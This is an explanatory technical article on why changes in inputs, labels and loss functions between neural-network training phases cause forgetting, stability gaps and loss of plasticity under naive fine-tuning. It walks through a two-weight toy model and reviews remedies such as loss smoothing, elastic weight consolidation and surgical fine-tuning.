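# How changes in inputs, learning signals and loss functions between training phases break naive fine-tuning

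## What can change between two phases of training

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and training is the search for good values for them. An engineer runs examples through the network and computes a loss, a single number that measures how far the outputs are from what they should be. The gradient of the loss gives a slope for each weight, which is how steeply the loss rises as that weight increases. Gradient descent moves every weight a small step against its slope, then repeats this on more examples, often millions of times. Once the slopes are close to zero, the network has converged, and no small change in the weights lowers the loss much further.

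Many networks are trained in several phases. A training phase is a stretch of training with one source of data, one kind of signal about what is right, and one loss function. Language models start with pretraining, a long phase on a very broad body of text that uses a next-token prediction loss. At each point in the text, the model gives a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next, and the loss is large when the actual next token had a small probability. Developers then usually move to supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which applies the same loss to pairs of prompts and desirable answers, and after that to reinforcement learning from human preferences. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) describes this order. Image classifiers and robot controllers are often trained in phases too. When a model moves from one phase to another, the first is called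 the source and the second the target.

The simplest way to move from one training phase to the next is naive fine-tuning, which keeps the source weights, drops the source data and loss, and runs gradient descent on the target objective alone. It takes little compute and often works well enough. It can also do serious damage, which depends on what changed between the phases.

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that gives a probability to each action a system could take. For a language model, the action is a whole answer, so the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) defines the policy as a probability distribution over the possible completions of a prompt. A reward is a number that scores an action after it is taken, without showing what a better action would have been. Training adjusts the policy to raise the average reward.

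The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution P is from another, Q:

$$D_{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_x P(x)\,\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

The KL divergence is zero when P and Q agree, and it grows when P puts weight on outcomes that Q treats as nearly impossible. Swapping P and Q can change its value a lot. *Continual Learning Should Move Beyond Incremental Classification* (Mitchell, Alliegro and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two bell-shaped clouds of points in the plane, a wide one and a narrow one whose centre lies inside it. The divergence is 2.8 bits from the narrow cloud to the wide one and 20.5 bits from the wide cloud to the narrow one, because points from the narrow cloud are plausible under the wide distribution, while most points from the wide cloud are very improbable under the narrow one. In reinforcement learning for language models, the KL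 divergence typically serves as a penalty that keeps the policy near a reference policy. *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm* (2025) notes that this reference is usually the SFT model that training started from.

### The objective of a phase

A compact way to write down a phase comes from Patil, Lobacheva and colleagues (2026), in *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift*, a preprint whose main business is to propose and test a remedy, loss smoothing, that moves gradually from the source objective to the target one. Their description of the problem does not depend on whether the remedy works. Phase number e has the objective

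$$J_e(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(u,s)\sim \mathcal{D}_e(\theta)}\big[\,\ell_e(\theta; u, s)\,\big]$$

Here θ stands for all the weights. The input u is whatever the model works on, such as an image, a prompt, a game state or a whole trajectory through a game. The signal s indicates what is right on that input, and may be a label, a next token, a reward or an estimate of future reward. The distribution D_e(θ) gives how often each pair of input and signal occurs during the phase. The loss function ℓ_e maps the weights, input and signal to a number, and E is the average of that number over the pairs. Training in phase e adjusts θ to make J_e small.

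The data distribution has a θ because it can depend on the model's weights. A fixed set of labelled photographs stays the same whatever the weights are, but in reinforcement learning the model produces part of its own training data. The objective in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) for training on human preferences averages over prompts from a fixed set and responses sampled from the current policy, so every weight update changes which responses are likely to be scored next. The dependence is stronger for an agent in a game, because its actions also determine which situations it encounters.

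The same dependence arises when the outside world reacts to a model, so a phase can change without anyone deliberately changing it. *Performative Prediction* (2020) defines a model's risk as its expected loss over the distribution D(θ) that its deployment produces, which is essentially the phase objective. The usual example is a lender's credit model. Applicants change their finances to suit the model, and weights fitted to the old applicants are then, in the words of the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), "most likely not optimal any more".

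Three things in the formula can differ from one phase to the next.

An input shift is a change in which inputs u the model receives. For example, a classifier might receive sketches instead of photographs, or a policy might reach a new part of the game.

A signal shift is a change in the signal s attached to an input. It happens when someone reassigns the labels or replaces the reward, or when an agent that learns from its own value targets revises its estimates.

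A loss shift is a change in ℓ itself, such as a move from imitating recorded actions to maximizing a score.

These changes can occur alone or together. In Patil and colleagues' interpretation, instruction tuning of a language model changes the inputs and the learning signals but not the form of the loss, while a robot controller that moves from recorded data to live practice may face all three changes.

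The boundaries between input, signal and loss shifts are partly a matter of convention. If a new phase flips the sign of every label, one can call that a signal shift, or keep the old labels and write a new loss function that flips them internally. Gradient descent takes exactly the same steps either way. Likewise, showing one kind of example twice as often has the same average effect as doubling its loss. A sensible convention is to call a change a loss shift only when the formula that compares output with signal changes. With that convention, the split is a useful description of training set-ups, but nothing in the network corresponds to it.

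### Why a converged model starts to move

The weights have stopped changing by the end of the source phase, but they start changing again as soon as the target phase begins, sometimes sharply.

Take first the case where the data do not depend on θ. Split the distribution of pairs into the distribution p of inputs and the rule q that gives signals for each input, and write θ₀ for the weights at the end of the source phase. For any combination of inputs, signals and loss, let g be the average gradient at θ₀:

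$$g(p,q,\ell) = \mathbb{E}_{u\sim p}\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim q(\cdot\mid u)}\big[\nabla_\theta\,\ell(\theta_0;u,s)\big]$$

With S for source and T for target, convergence means that g(p_S, q_S, ℓ_S) = 0. The gradient that the first target update follows is g(p_T, q_T, ℓ_T). Change one ingredient at a time, and this target gradient becomes a sum of three differences:

$$\begin{aligned} g(p_T,q_T,\ell_T) ={}& \big[g(p_T,q_S,\ell_S)-g(p_S,q_S,\ell_S)\big] \\ &+ \big[g(p_T,q_T,\ell_S)-g(p_T,q_S,\ell_S)\big] \\ &+ \big[g(p_T,q_T,\ell_T)-g(p_T,q_T,\ell_S)\big] \end{aligned}$$

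The top line is the gradient from the new inputs under the old rule and the old loss. The middle line adds the effect of the new signals, and the bottom line adds the effect of the new loss. Everything else cancels because the source gradient was zero. De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2022), in *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning*, point out that a model that has just converged on an old task has almost no gradient on that task, so even if the old data were still available, they would not counteract the first update. Naive fine-tuning has no old data to counteract later updates either.

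The top line applies the old signal rule to new inputs, but sometimes that rule does not cover them. The rule for labeling digits, for example, does not define a correct answer for a picture of a giraffe. The middle line applies the old loss to new signals, which makes no sense if the new signals are of a different kind. A next-token loss cannot take a reward of 0.7 as its input, so when training switches from imitation to reward, we have to treat the changes in signal and loss as a single change. If the data depend on θ, the full gradient also has a term for how changing the weights changes which data the model receives.

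The size of each share also depends on the order of the changes. If the signals change before the inputs, the total stays the same but the shares differ, sometimes greatly, as a model with two weights shows.

### A model with two weights

Suppose a model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with both weights starting at zero, and is trained on a single example, the input (1, 0) with label 1. Gradient descent ends at w = (1, 0). The second weight never moves because x₂ is zero.

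Many other weights would fit this example equally well, and which of them gradient descent finds is not an accident. For a linear model with more weights than the data can pin down, trained to convergence on squared error, it ends at the fitting solution closest to where it started. Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022), in *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, build a whole theory of forgetting on this fact. For a single example with input x and label y the new weights are

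$$w_{\text{new}} = w + \frac{y - w\cdot x}{\|x\|^2}\,x$$

so the correction points along the new input and is just large enough to remove the error.

In the input shift, the true rule is x₁ + x₂ in both phases, but the target phase trains on (1, 1), whose label is 2. The model predicts 1, and training splits the missing 1 evenly between the two weights, which gives w = (1.5, 0.5). This fits the new example perfectly, but on the old input the model now predicts 1.5 when the label is 1. Setting w = (1, 1) would have fitted both examples, because w₁ was already right and only w₂ needed to change. The new example alone can't determine which weight was wrong. Patil and colleagues describe the danger of a hard switch (their name for naive fine-tuning) similarly. They say the updates are large and poorly directed when the model has the least information about what it should preserve.

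How much the model forgets depends on the angle between the old and new inputs. If the new input is (2, 0) with label 2, the old weights already fit it and don't change. If it is (0, 1) with label 1, the correction changes only w₂, giving weights (1, 1), which still fit the old example. Evron and colleagues prove that for two tasks, there is no forgetting, whatever the labels, exactly when every angle between the tasks' inputs is 0 or 90 degrees. After one pass through the data, the forgetting in their bound scales with cos²θ(1 − cos²θ), where θ is the angle between inputs. This peaks at 45 degrees, the angle between (1, 0) and (1, 1). Moderately related tasks therefore risk the most forgetting, at least in linear models after a single pass. They also construct longer sequences of tasks that a single set of weights could solve, but on which the model ends up forgetting nearly everything.

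For the signal shift, the model starts again from w = (1, 0), but the old input (1, 0) is relabelled as −1. Training moves the weights to (−1, 0). This conflict is harsher because no weights can give both 1 and −1 on the same input. The theory just described does not cover it, since it assumes that some single model fits all the tasks. Even if the old label is now wrong and losing it does no harm, the update still does damage because it changes a weight that other inputs use. For example, neither phase trained on the input (1, 1), whose true value is still 2. The model predicted 1 there before the relabelling and predicts −1 afterwards, so its error grows from 1 to 3.

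The loss shift can be shown with the same input, (1, 0), appearing three times with labels 0, 0 and 3. Training with squared error gives a prediction of 1, the mean of the labels, so the source weights are again (1, 0). The second phase changes only the loss, to absolute error. Under squared error, each example pulls on the prediction in proportion to its error, so at 1 the two examples labelled 0 balance the one labelled 3. Under absolute error, every example pulls equally, so the two labelled 0 outweigh the one labelled 3 and the prediction falls to the median, 0. On the same data, average squared error rises from 2 to 3 and average absolute error falls from 4/3 to 1, so whether the model has got worse depends on which loss is used to measure it.

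The share of a gradient change attributed to the inputs or the labels depends on which is changed first. Suppose that the target phase both moves to the input (1, 1) and flips the sign of every label, so that the label for this input is −2. With half the squared error as the loss, the gradient is the error times the input. Changing the inputs first attributes (−1, −1) to the inputs and (4, 4) to the labels. Changing the labels first attributes (2, 0) to the labels and (1, 3) to the inputs. The total is (3, 3) in both cases, but the inputs' share changes sign. Any claim that some percentage of a model's trouble came from the new inputs must therefore specify the order or rest on an experiment in which only one thing changed.

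### Covariate shift, label shift and concept drift

The literature often uses older statistical terms for changes in data. With u for inputs and s for labels, as above, these terms correspond to the three shifts as follows.

| Established name | What changes | What stays the same | In the three-way split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | p(u) | p(s given u) | Input shift |
| Concept shift or concept drift | p(s given u) | p(u) | Signal shift |
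| Label shift or prior probability shift | p(s) | p(u given s) | Usually an input shift and a signal shift together |
| No established name | the loss function | p(u) and p(s given u) | Loss shift |

The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) illustrates covariate shift with a classifier that learned to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to classify cartoons. The images look different, but a cartoon cat still has the label "cat". *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) illustrates concept shift with newspapers. Two cities may have identical streams of articles, but which ones count as local news and which as world news depends on where the paper is. A footnote in the thesis *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) gives an extreme case, in which the probabilities of the two answers in a yes-or-no task are reversed. The two tasks are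 then opposites even though only a distribution has changed, as with the label of −1 above.

Label shift can change both the inputs and the learning signal. Suppose a disease becomes more common while its symptoms stay the same, and 90 percent of sick people and 10 percent of healthy people have a certain symptom. If the share of people who are sick rises from 1 to 10 percent, the probability that someone with the symptom has the disease rises from about 8 to 50 percent. This is a signal shift, because the right answer for the same input has changed. The share of people with the symptom also rises, from 10.8 to 18 percent, which is an input shift. The two shifts occur together whenever the classes overlap. If every input belonged to one class with certainty, only the inputs would change.

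*Drift Happens* (2026), a study of how models perform as data age, finds that the types of data shift in the table rarely occur in isolation. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) warns that when the inputs and the labelling rule both change, remedies designed for only one of those changes can fail.

The established names usually compare training data with the data a finished model receives in use. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), for instance, defines distribution shift as a mismatch between the training distribution and the test distribution. In that setting the weights stay frozen, and the concern is that they are wrong for the new data. Between two training phases the weights change, so there is also concern about how that change affects everything the model could do before. The last row has no established name because a deployed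 model is no longer being trained, so there is no second loss function to compare with the first. In work on learning from a sequence of tasks, however, Mitchell and colleagues count new loss terms, alongside shifts in the data, as reasons why standard training fails.

Changes between training phases are also easier to detect than changes after deployment. A deployed model often gets inputs without labels, and then a pure concept shift cannot be detected. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) shows this for models that make predictions from tables of data. Scrambling which class goes with which label cut accuracy by 52 to 98 percentage points, yet on nine of ten datasets the score of an alarm that used only inputs stayed within 0.03 of its value with no shift. No alarm without labels could have done better, since the inputs had not changed. In a new training phase, the new signals are available from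 the first batch, and the loss jumps immediately. The difficulty is how gradient descent responds to the change.

### Three kinds of harm

People often use "forgetting" for everything that goes wrong when a model moves from one training phase to the next. The term covers three harms that are worth distinguishing, because a method can fix one without fixing the others.

Forgetting proper is a lasting drop in what the model could do before the target phase. Its basic cause, as in the two-weight model, is that training on the new task moves the weights away from the values that suited the old one (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024, *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting*). McCloskey and Cohen, and separately Ratcliff, trained simple networks on one set of data after another and found drastic forgetting, even after a little training on the new set. Hinton and colleagues had guessed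 in 1986 that the many small updates for a new task would mostly cancel out in their effect on old ones. The same network can learn both tasks if their examples are interleaved, so lack of capacity doesn't explain the forgetting. Similarly, the two-weight model could have learned both tasks with w = (1, 1).

Apart from forgetting the source task, a fine-tuned model may learn the target task poorly because of its old weights. In the two-weight model, training from zero on only (1, 1) with label 2 gives weights of (1, 1), the true rule. Training from the source weights gives (1.5, 0.5). Both fit the training example, but on a new input such as (1, 2), where the right answer is 3, the fresh model gives 3 and the fine-tuned one gives 2.5. The fresh model does better partly by luck, since starting from zero favours rules that weigh the two inputs equally. Pretrained weights are usually a great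 help, but they can be a handicap, and measuring forgetting does not reveal this. Deep networks, unlike linear models, can also suffer loss of plasticity, where a network becomes worse at learning anything new after much training. Protecting against forgetting can also make the model learn the target less well, a trade-off that van de Ven and colleagues describe under its usual name, the stability-plasticity dilemma.

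The last harm is a temporary collapse, in which the old abilities drop sharply just after the switch and then partly or wholly recover. De Lange and colleagues named it the stability gap. They found it by testing networks after every update, when the usual practice was to test only at the end of each task. It appeared even with methods used to prevent forgetting. The leading one, replay, mixes stored source examples into the target training. After a sequence of twenty image-classification tasks, a network trained with replay had an average accuracy of 32.9 percent over all the tasks, but during training its accuracy on earlier tasks had fallen to an average low of 0.5 percent. Testing only once every thousand updates missed part of this fall and gave the low as 3.6 percent.

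The two-weight model shows how performance on an old example can collapse and recover under replay. Start at w = (1, 0) and train on both examples together, (1, 0) with label 1 and (1, 1) with label 2, using half the squared error on each and a step size of 0.5. On the first step the old example has zero error and so no gradient, and the new example alone moves the weights to (1.5, 0.5), which is where naive fine-tuning ends up. The old example now has an error of 0.5, so it contributes a gradient too. Over the next four steps its error goes to 0.25, 0.25, 0.19 and 0.16, and the weights eventually reach (1, 1). Smaller steps reduce the temporary rise in error but don't remove it. De Lange and colleagues explain the gap in deep networks in the same way, with replay preserving old knowledge at least partly by losing some of it and then relearning it.

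Their explanation also applies to methods other than replay. A penalty on moving away from the old weights has zero gradient until the weights move, and a penalty on the KL divergence between the old and new models' outputs has zero gradient while the two models are identical. The KL penalty that holds a language model near its reference policy therefore has no effect on the first update if training starts from the reference model. Whether a visible collapse follows depends on how strongly the target pushes the model.

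A bigger shift in inputs deepens the temporary drop in accuracy on earlier data. De Lange and colleagues trained a network with replay on three versions of a set of handwritten digits, each rotated further than the last. When they raised the rotation between versions from 10 to 80 degrees, final average accuracy fell by only 6.6 points, but average minimum accuracy on earlier versions fell from 94.3 to 69.2 percent.

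The gap can appear even without a shift in distribution. In *Chunking* (2023), the successive portions of data all came from the same distribution, and test accuracy still dropped suddenly at the start of a new portion in all but one of the plots. The usual explanation is that a network performs poorly on unfamiliar examples at first, which produces large gradients. Presumably even a similar portion is unfamiliar enough to a network that has fitted the previous one closely. *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning* (2023) reports the gap even with full replay, where every old example stays in the training mix, and concludes that better approximations to the joint loss cannot remove it on their own. The gap is also not confined to small image models, since *Exploring the Stability Gap in Continual Learning* (2024) lists continued pretraining of language models among the settings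 where researchers have seen it.

If nobody uses the model until training is over, a temporary collapse mainly adds the computation needed for relearning. For a system that learns while in use, the main concern is how far performance falls, and De Lange and colleagues add that someone who controls the incoming data could cause the fall deliberately. Nothing in the objective of naive fine-tuning restores the old abilities, so the two-weight model stays at (1.5, 0.5) however long it is trained on (1, 1).

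## Changing one thing at a time with scrambled pixels and shuffled labels

When inputs, learning signals and loss functions all change at once, it is hard to tell which change caused the damage. Patil and colleagues therefore ran two artificial experiments that each change only one of the three. Both use CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles in ten classes, and both keep the loss function the same. That loss is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the right class.

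The scrambled-pixel experiment is an input shift. Each new task applies its own random reordering of the pixels to every photograph, while the labels stay the same. A scrambled photograph looks like static to a person, but the scrambling destroys no information, because it is the same for every image. The shuffled-label experiment is a signal shift. The photographs stay the same but the class names are swapped, so every cat might now be labeled "ship" and every ship "frog".

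The network is small, with three layers of weights. The first layer turns the 3,072 numbers of an image into 100 numbers, the second turns those into another 100, and the third turns those into ten scores, one per class. Between layers, the ReLU function replaces every negative number with zero. The network trains on 100 tasks in a row, taking 20,000 gradient steps of 256 images on each, or about a hundred passes through the photographs per task. Patil and colleagues repeated every run with ten random seeds.

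After each switch, the experiment measures accuracy only on the new task. It therefore tests whether the weights left over from earlier tasks help or hinder learning the next one, rather than how much the network forgets.

### Which layers have to change

Suppose the first layer multiplies an image x by a matrix of weights W, and the next task presents the reordered image Px instead. A first layer with weights WP⁻¹ would then give exactly the same output as before:

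$$(WP^{-1})(Px) = Wx$$

The later layers would receive the same numbers as in the old task, so they could stay as they are. With shuffled labels, the first two layers can stay, and only the ten rows of the last layer need reordering. That layer holds 1,000 of this network's 318,200 connection weights, or 0.3 percent, whereas the first layer, which has to change for scrambled pixels, holds 307,200, or about 97 percent.

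These solutions exist, but nothing in gradient descent favours them. To locate the changes, Patil and colleagues compared each layer's activations, the numbers it outputs, with those of the same network at the end of the first task. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. In the pixel experiment, they gave each version of the network images scrambled in the same way as those it had last trained on.

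Naive fine-tuning changed activations that could have stayed the same. With scrambled pixels, the output of the first layer changed a lot, so the deeper layers had to adapt to new inputs. With shuffled labels, the output of the middle layer changed even though the photographs were the same. Low similarity between the old and new activations does not prove that the features got worse, since a network that relearned the same features in different units would also score low.

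### Loss smoothing

The remedy that Patil and colleagues propose replaces the sudden switch with a blend of the two objectives:

$$J_\alpha(\theta) = (1-\alpha)\,J_{\text{source}}(\theta) + \alpha\,J_{\text{target}}(\theta), \qquad \alpha = \min(k/\tau,\,1)$$

Here k counts the steps since the switch and τ is the length of the ramp. At the first step α is 0 and the network still trains on the old task. After τ steps α is 1 and training becomes ordinary fine-tuning. The source objective needs some old data, and in this experiment one stored batch of 256 old examples was generally enough. Fewer could hurt, and more gave no further benefit.

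In the two-weight model, the source example was the input (1, 0) with label 1, and the target example was the input (1, 1) with label 2. Naive fine-tuning ended at the weights (1.5, 0.5), which fit only the target example. For any α strictly between 0 and 1, the blended loss has its only minimum at the weights (1, 1), which fit both examples. If the ramp is slow enough, the weights reach this minimum before the source term disappears, and they stay there because the gradient of the target loss is also zero at that point.

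Loss smoothing gave higher test accuracy than naive fine-tuning in both experiments, by a larger margin on later tasks. It also raised accuracy on the training images, although an extra term that ties the network to outdated data would normally make the new data harder to fit. This suggests that smoothing made the network easier to train, rather than only preventing overfitting. Consistent with this, smoothing kept the first layer's output in the pixel experiment and the middle layer's output in the label experiment much closer to those of the first task than naive fine-tuning did. The final predictions changed about as much under both methods.

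The best ramp was 500 steps for scrambled pixels and 5,000 for shuffled labels, out of 20,000 steps per task. These optima are rough because Patil and colleagues tried only six lengths between 100 and 20,000 steps. When the ramp filled the whole task, accuracy dropped markedly in both experiments because the network trained mostly on data that no longer mattered. All methods had the same search over learning rates and weight decay (a gradual shrinking of all weights), but smoothing also had the ramp length to tune. The results also come from a preprint by the people who proposed the method.

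### Why a slow start was enough for pixels

Loss smoothing gives the target loss a small weight at first, so it also makes the first steps on the new task small. Engineers often get that effect from learning-rate warm-up, in which the step size starts near zero and grows. To test whether small early steps explain the benefit of smoothing, Patil and colleagues kept the growing weight α on the new task and set the source term to zero. This did about as well as loss smoothing with scrambled pixels but barely helped with shuffled labels.

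They claim in the main text that warm-up cannot explain the benefit of smoothing, but this control supports that only for the labels. For the pixels, a method that uses no information about the old task, no stored data and no extra computation gets the same result. Smoothing also processes twice as many examples per step during the ramp, so they tested naive fine-tuning with a doubled batch, which helped slightly but did not close the gap.

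The difference between warm-up and smoothing is clearest when the steps are very small. Warm-up multiplies the loss by α, which then changes only how fast the weights move along their path. In the two-weight model, they still end at (1.5, 0.5), because every update points in the direction (1, 1) whatever its size. Smoothing adds the old objective, which changes the path itself. Warm-up can therefore help only where the early steps are too large or too noisy to follow the intended path. On this reading, oversized early steps caused most of the damage with scrambled pixels, while with shuffled labels the direction was wrong too.

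The updates probably go in the wrong direction because the last layer still gives a high "ship" score to features of ships. If cats are now labeled "ship", training can lower the loss by changing the earlier layers until cats produce ship-like features. This helps with cats for a while, but it destroys the distinction between cats and ships, which the new task still needs, and a lower learning rate only slows the damage.

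Under smoothing, the old labels counteract this. Cross-entropy is linear in the label, so blending the two losses over the same photographs is equivalent to training on blended labels. At α = 0.3, the best prediction for a photograph of a cat is 70 percent "cat" and 30 percent "ship". Because the blended labels change slowly, the predictions can follow them without ever being badly wrong. Patil and colleagues show that the last layer then does most of the adapting, but they don't show why.

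### Elastic weight consolidation

Instead of replaying old data, one can hold the old weights in place. The best-known method of this kind is elastic weight consolidation (EWC), from Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. While the network learns a task B after a task A, EWC minimizes

$$J_B(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_{0,i})^2$$

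J_B is the ordinary objective of task B. A quadratic penalty pulls each weight back toward θ₀, its value at the end of task A. The strength of the pull, F_i, comes from the Fisher information, which near a minimum measures how sharply the loss on task A curves as that weight changes. Weights that mattered to task A are therefore held tightly, while the others can move almost freely. λ sets how much the old task counts overall. The method relies on large networks having many equally good solutions, so that one for task B probably lies close to the one for task A.

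Kirkpatrick and colleagues also tested EWC on handwritten digits with scrambled pixels, but they judged it by how well the network remembered earlier tasks. Plain gradient descent forgot them. Penalizing changes to every weight equally preserved the first task better but left the network too little freedom to learn the next. EWC preserved earlier tasks while still learning new ones. They also measured how far two tasks relied on the same weights. When the scrambling covered only an 8-by-8 square in the middle of the image, the tasks shared weights throughout the network. With a 26-by-26 square, which is nearly the whole image, they shared little in the early layers but still relied on the same weights near the output. This fits the argument that only the first layer has to change.

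When Patil and colleagues replaced the replayed data with the EWC penalty, using the same fading schedule, the penalty helped the network learn the next task much less than loss smoothing did. This doesn't contradict the 2016 result, because remembering old tasks was no longer the goal. They attribute the difference to EWC being local. The penalty is a parabola fitted to the old loss at one point, and it may no longer resemble that loss once the weights have moved away. In the two-weight model the parabola is exact, since the old loss depends only on the first weight and is itself a parabola, so EWC would lead to (1, 1), just as replay does. The parabola isn't guaranteed to be exact in a network with ReLU units, and 20,000 steps on newly scrambled images move the first layer's weights far from the point where it was fitted.

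### Choosing which layers to train

If we know in advance which layers need to change, we can freeze the rest. In *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022) tested this by taking networks trained on a large source dataset and fine-tuning them on a small target dataset. They trained only one block of layers in each run and compared the results with training all the layers. The numbers below are percent accuracy on new target images.

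| Target data | No fine-tuning | All layers | Best single block | Location of best block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-C (corrupted photographs) | 52.6 | 79.9 | 82.8 | First |
| ImageNet-C (corrupted photographs) | 18.2 | 50.7 | 51.6 | First |
| Living-17 (new subtypes of each class) | 80.7 | 92.8 | 93.2 | Middle |
| Entity-30 (new subtypes of each class) | 58.6 | 79.3 | 81.2 | Middle |
| CIFAR-Flip (labels in reverse order) | 0 | 85.9 | 93.8 | Last layer |
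| Waterbirds (misleading cue removed) | 31.7 | 88.0 | 89.9 | Last layer |
| CelebA (misleading cue removed) | 27.8 | 82.2 | 86.2 | Last layer |

CIFAR-Flip closely resembles the shuffled-label experiment, with one fixed shuffle that turns label 0 into 9, 1 into 8, and so on. It also shows the largest gap between training the whole network and training only the last layer. Training the whole network scored nearly eight points lower, even though the photographs had not changed.

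However, knowing whether the inputs or the signals changed is not enough to identify the best layer to train. In CelebA, the task is to recognize hair colour, which is correlated with gender in the source data. The target data contain equal numbers of each combination of hair colour and gender. Each picture keeps its label and only the mix of pictures changes, so this is an input shift in the terms used here, yet the last layer was the best one to train. The network already had the useful features, but its last layer weighted them wrongly. The best layer to train depends on which step of the network's computation has become wrong, and a change in inputs can make any step wrong.

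Lee and colleagues explain the pattern with a two-layer network, f(x) = vᵀφ(Bx), where B holds the first-layer weights, v the last-layer weights, and φ is the ReLU. If the target inputs are Ax for some invertible matrix A and the labels stay the same, changing the first layer to BA⁻¹ undoes the change exactly. Scrambling pixels is the special case where A only reorders the inputs. Changing v alone may not be enough, because the old first layer can lose information about the new inputs. If the inputs stay the same and every label is multiplied by a number t, changing the last layer to tv is enough, but changing B alone may fail. For example, if the last-layer weights are all positive, the output can never be negative, so no first layer can fit negative labels.

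This explains why training the right layer is enough, but not why training the others too should do harm. Lee and colleagues prove that in some cases with few target examples, first-layer training reaches zero target loss with high probability, while full fine-tuning never does. For example, suppose a network with one hidden unit and no ReLU predicts v(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂), and training on the input (1, 0) with label 1 has left v = 1, b₁ = 1 and b₂ = 0. In the target phase both (1, 0) and (0, 1) have label 1, but the small training set contains only (0, 1). Training only the first layer raises b₂ to 1, which makes both predictions right. Full fine-tuning with small steps raises v and b₂ together until their product is 1, at about v = 1.27 and b₂ = 0.79. This corrects the prediction for (0, 1) but raises the prediction for (1, 0) from 1 to 1.27, because that prediction also depends on v.

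Lee and colleagues say the benefit depends on having little target data. On corrupted photographs, the advantage of training only the first block shrank as they added examples. The benefit also varied in a more artificial test, in which they added random noise to one block of a trained network and then retrained different parts. With noise in the first block, retraining only that block restored accuracy to 92.5 percent, compared with 87.8 percent for retraining everything and 33.7 percent for retraining only the last layer. With noise anywhere else, the accuracy from retraining everything was within one percentage point of that from retraining only the damaged part. Choosing the wrong layers is therefore much riskier than training all of them.

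Finding the best block by trial takes one training run per block. Lee and colleagues also tried a shortcut that gives each group of weights a learning rate proportional to the size of its gradient relative to the size of the weights. It matched or beat full fine-tuning on all seven datasets but closed only part of the gap to tuning the best block, reaching 87.7 percent accuracy on CIFAR-Flip. Loss smoothing avoids having to choose layers but requires some of the old data, which surgical fine-tuning does not.

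### The drop just after a switch

The stability gap, the temporary collapse of old abilities after a switch, appears within a few updates. In the twenty-task experiment by De Lange and colleagues, the steepest fall in accuracy within any ten updates averaged 56.6 points across tasks. Gradient Episodic Memory did not prevent the gap, even though it corrects each update so that, to a first approximation, the update does not raise the loss on stored examples of any earlier task. On handwritten digits, its gap was much larger than plain replay's, and De Lange and colleagues leave the reason open.

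Patil and colleagues tested smoothing on this problem with Split-CIFAR-10, which divides the ten classes into five tasks of two classes each. Each photograph keeps its label, so only the inputs change. Here the network has to remember the earlier classes, so the old data never disappear completely. With ρ as the long-run weight of replayed examples, and a rising from 0 to 1 after a switch, the weights are

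$$w_{\text{new}} = a(1-\rho), \qquad w_{\text{old}} = (1-a)(1-\rho) + a\rho$$

where "old" refers to the task that has just ended. With ρ = 0.25, for example, its examples go from a weight of 0.75 down to 0.25 while the new examples go from 0 up to 0.75. The drop in accuracy on earlier tasks was substantially smaller than with a hard switch. This makes sense, because replayed examples have almost no gradient at first. With a ramp, the pull of the new task also starts at zero and grows slowly enough for the old examples to counteract it.

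The same drop occurs in reinforcement learning. In *The Stability Gap in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Pusch, Sabatelli and van de Ven (2026) used two simple balancing problems in which the agent observes four numbers, such as the position of a cart and the angle of a pole. For each new task, they multiplied those numbers by a random matrix that preserves lengths and angles, much like scrambling pixels, and left the physics and rewards unchanged. The agents kept practising every earlier task in equal proportion. Even so, with each of the four learning algorithms, performance on an earlier task dropped sharply after at least one switch.

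They then checked whether the drop was unavoidable by measuring performance along a straight line from the weights at the end of one task to the weights at the end of the next. For two of the four algorithms, performance on the first task stayed high on average all along that line, although it had collapsed during training, so a path that avoided the drop existed, but training did not follow it. For the other two, performance also fell along the line, so any path that avoided the drop would have had to curve.

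### Why networks get harder to train

Loss smoothing's lead grew over the 100 tasks, which raises the question of how training on a long sequence of tasks affects a network. *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* (Lyle, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) defines a network as having lost plasticity if it can no longer minimize its objective as effectively as a network with fresh random weights. Other researchers use the term for worse accuracy on unseen data, which can occur even while the training loss stays low.

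The standard test is harsher than shuffling class names. It gives each image a random label, so two cats may have different labels, and redraws the labels for each new task. With no rule to learn, the network has to memorize. Hardly any features carry over, so a falling score means the network has become worse at fitting anything, not that it has failed to reuse features. In *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, Liu and Mou (2026) ran this test on handwritten digits with a four-layer network, and training accuracy fell from 100 percent to random guessing within 50 tasks. Scrambling pixels did far less harm. Test accuracy dropped by around 10 percent over 100 tasks, probably because the network could reuse what it had learned.

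Early explanations centred on neurons that stop activating. In a 2024 *Nature* paper, Dohare, Sutton and colleagues proposed resetting the least-used neurons during training. Lyle and colleagues traced how units die right after the labels change. The network is still confident but now wrong about most images, and its predictions become much less certain during the first updates. The same updates lower the inputs of many units for nearly every image. A ReLU unit whose input is always negative outputs zero and passes no gradient back, so its incoming weights stay frozen unless the layers below it happen to change.

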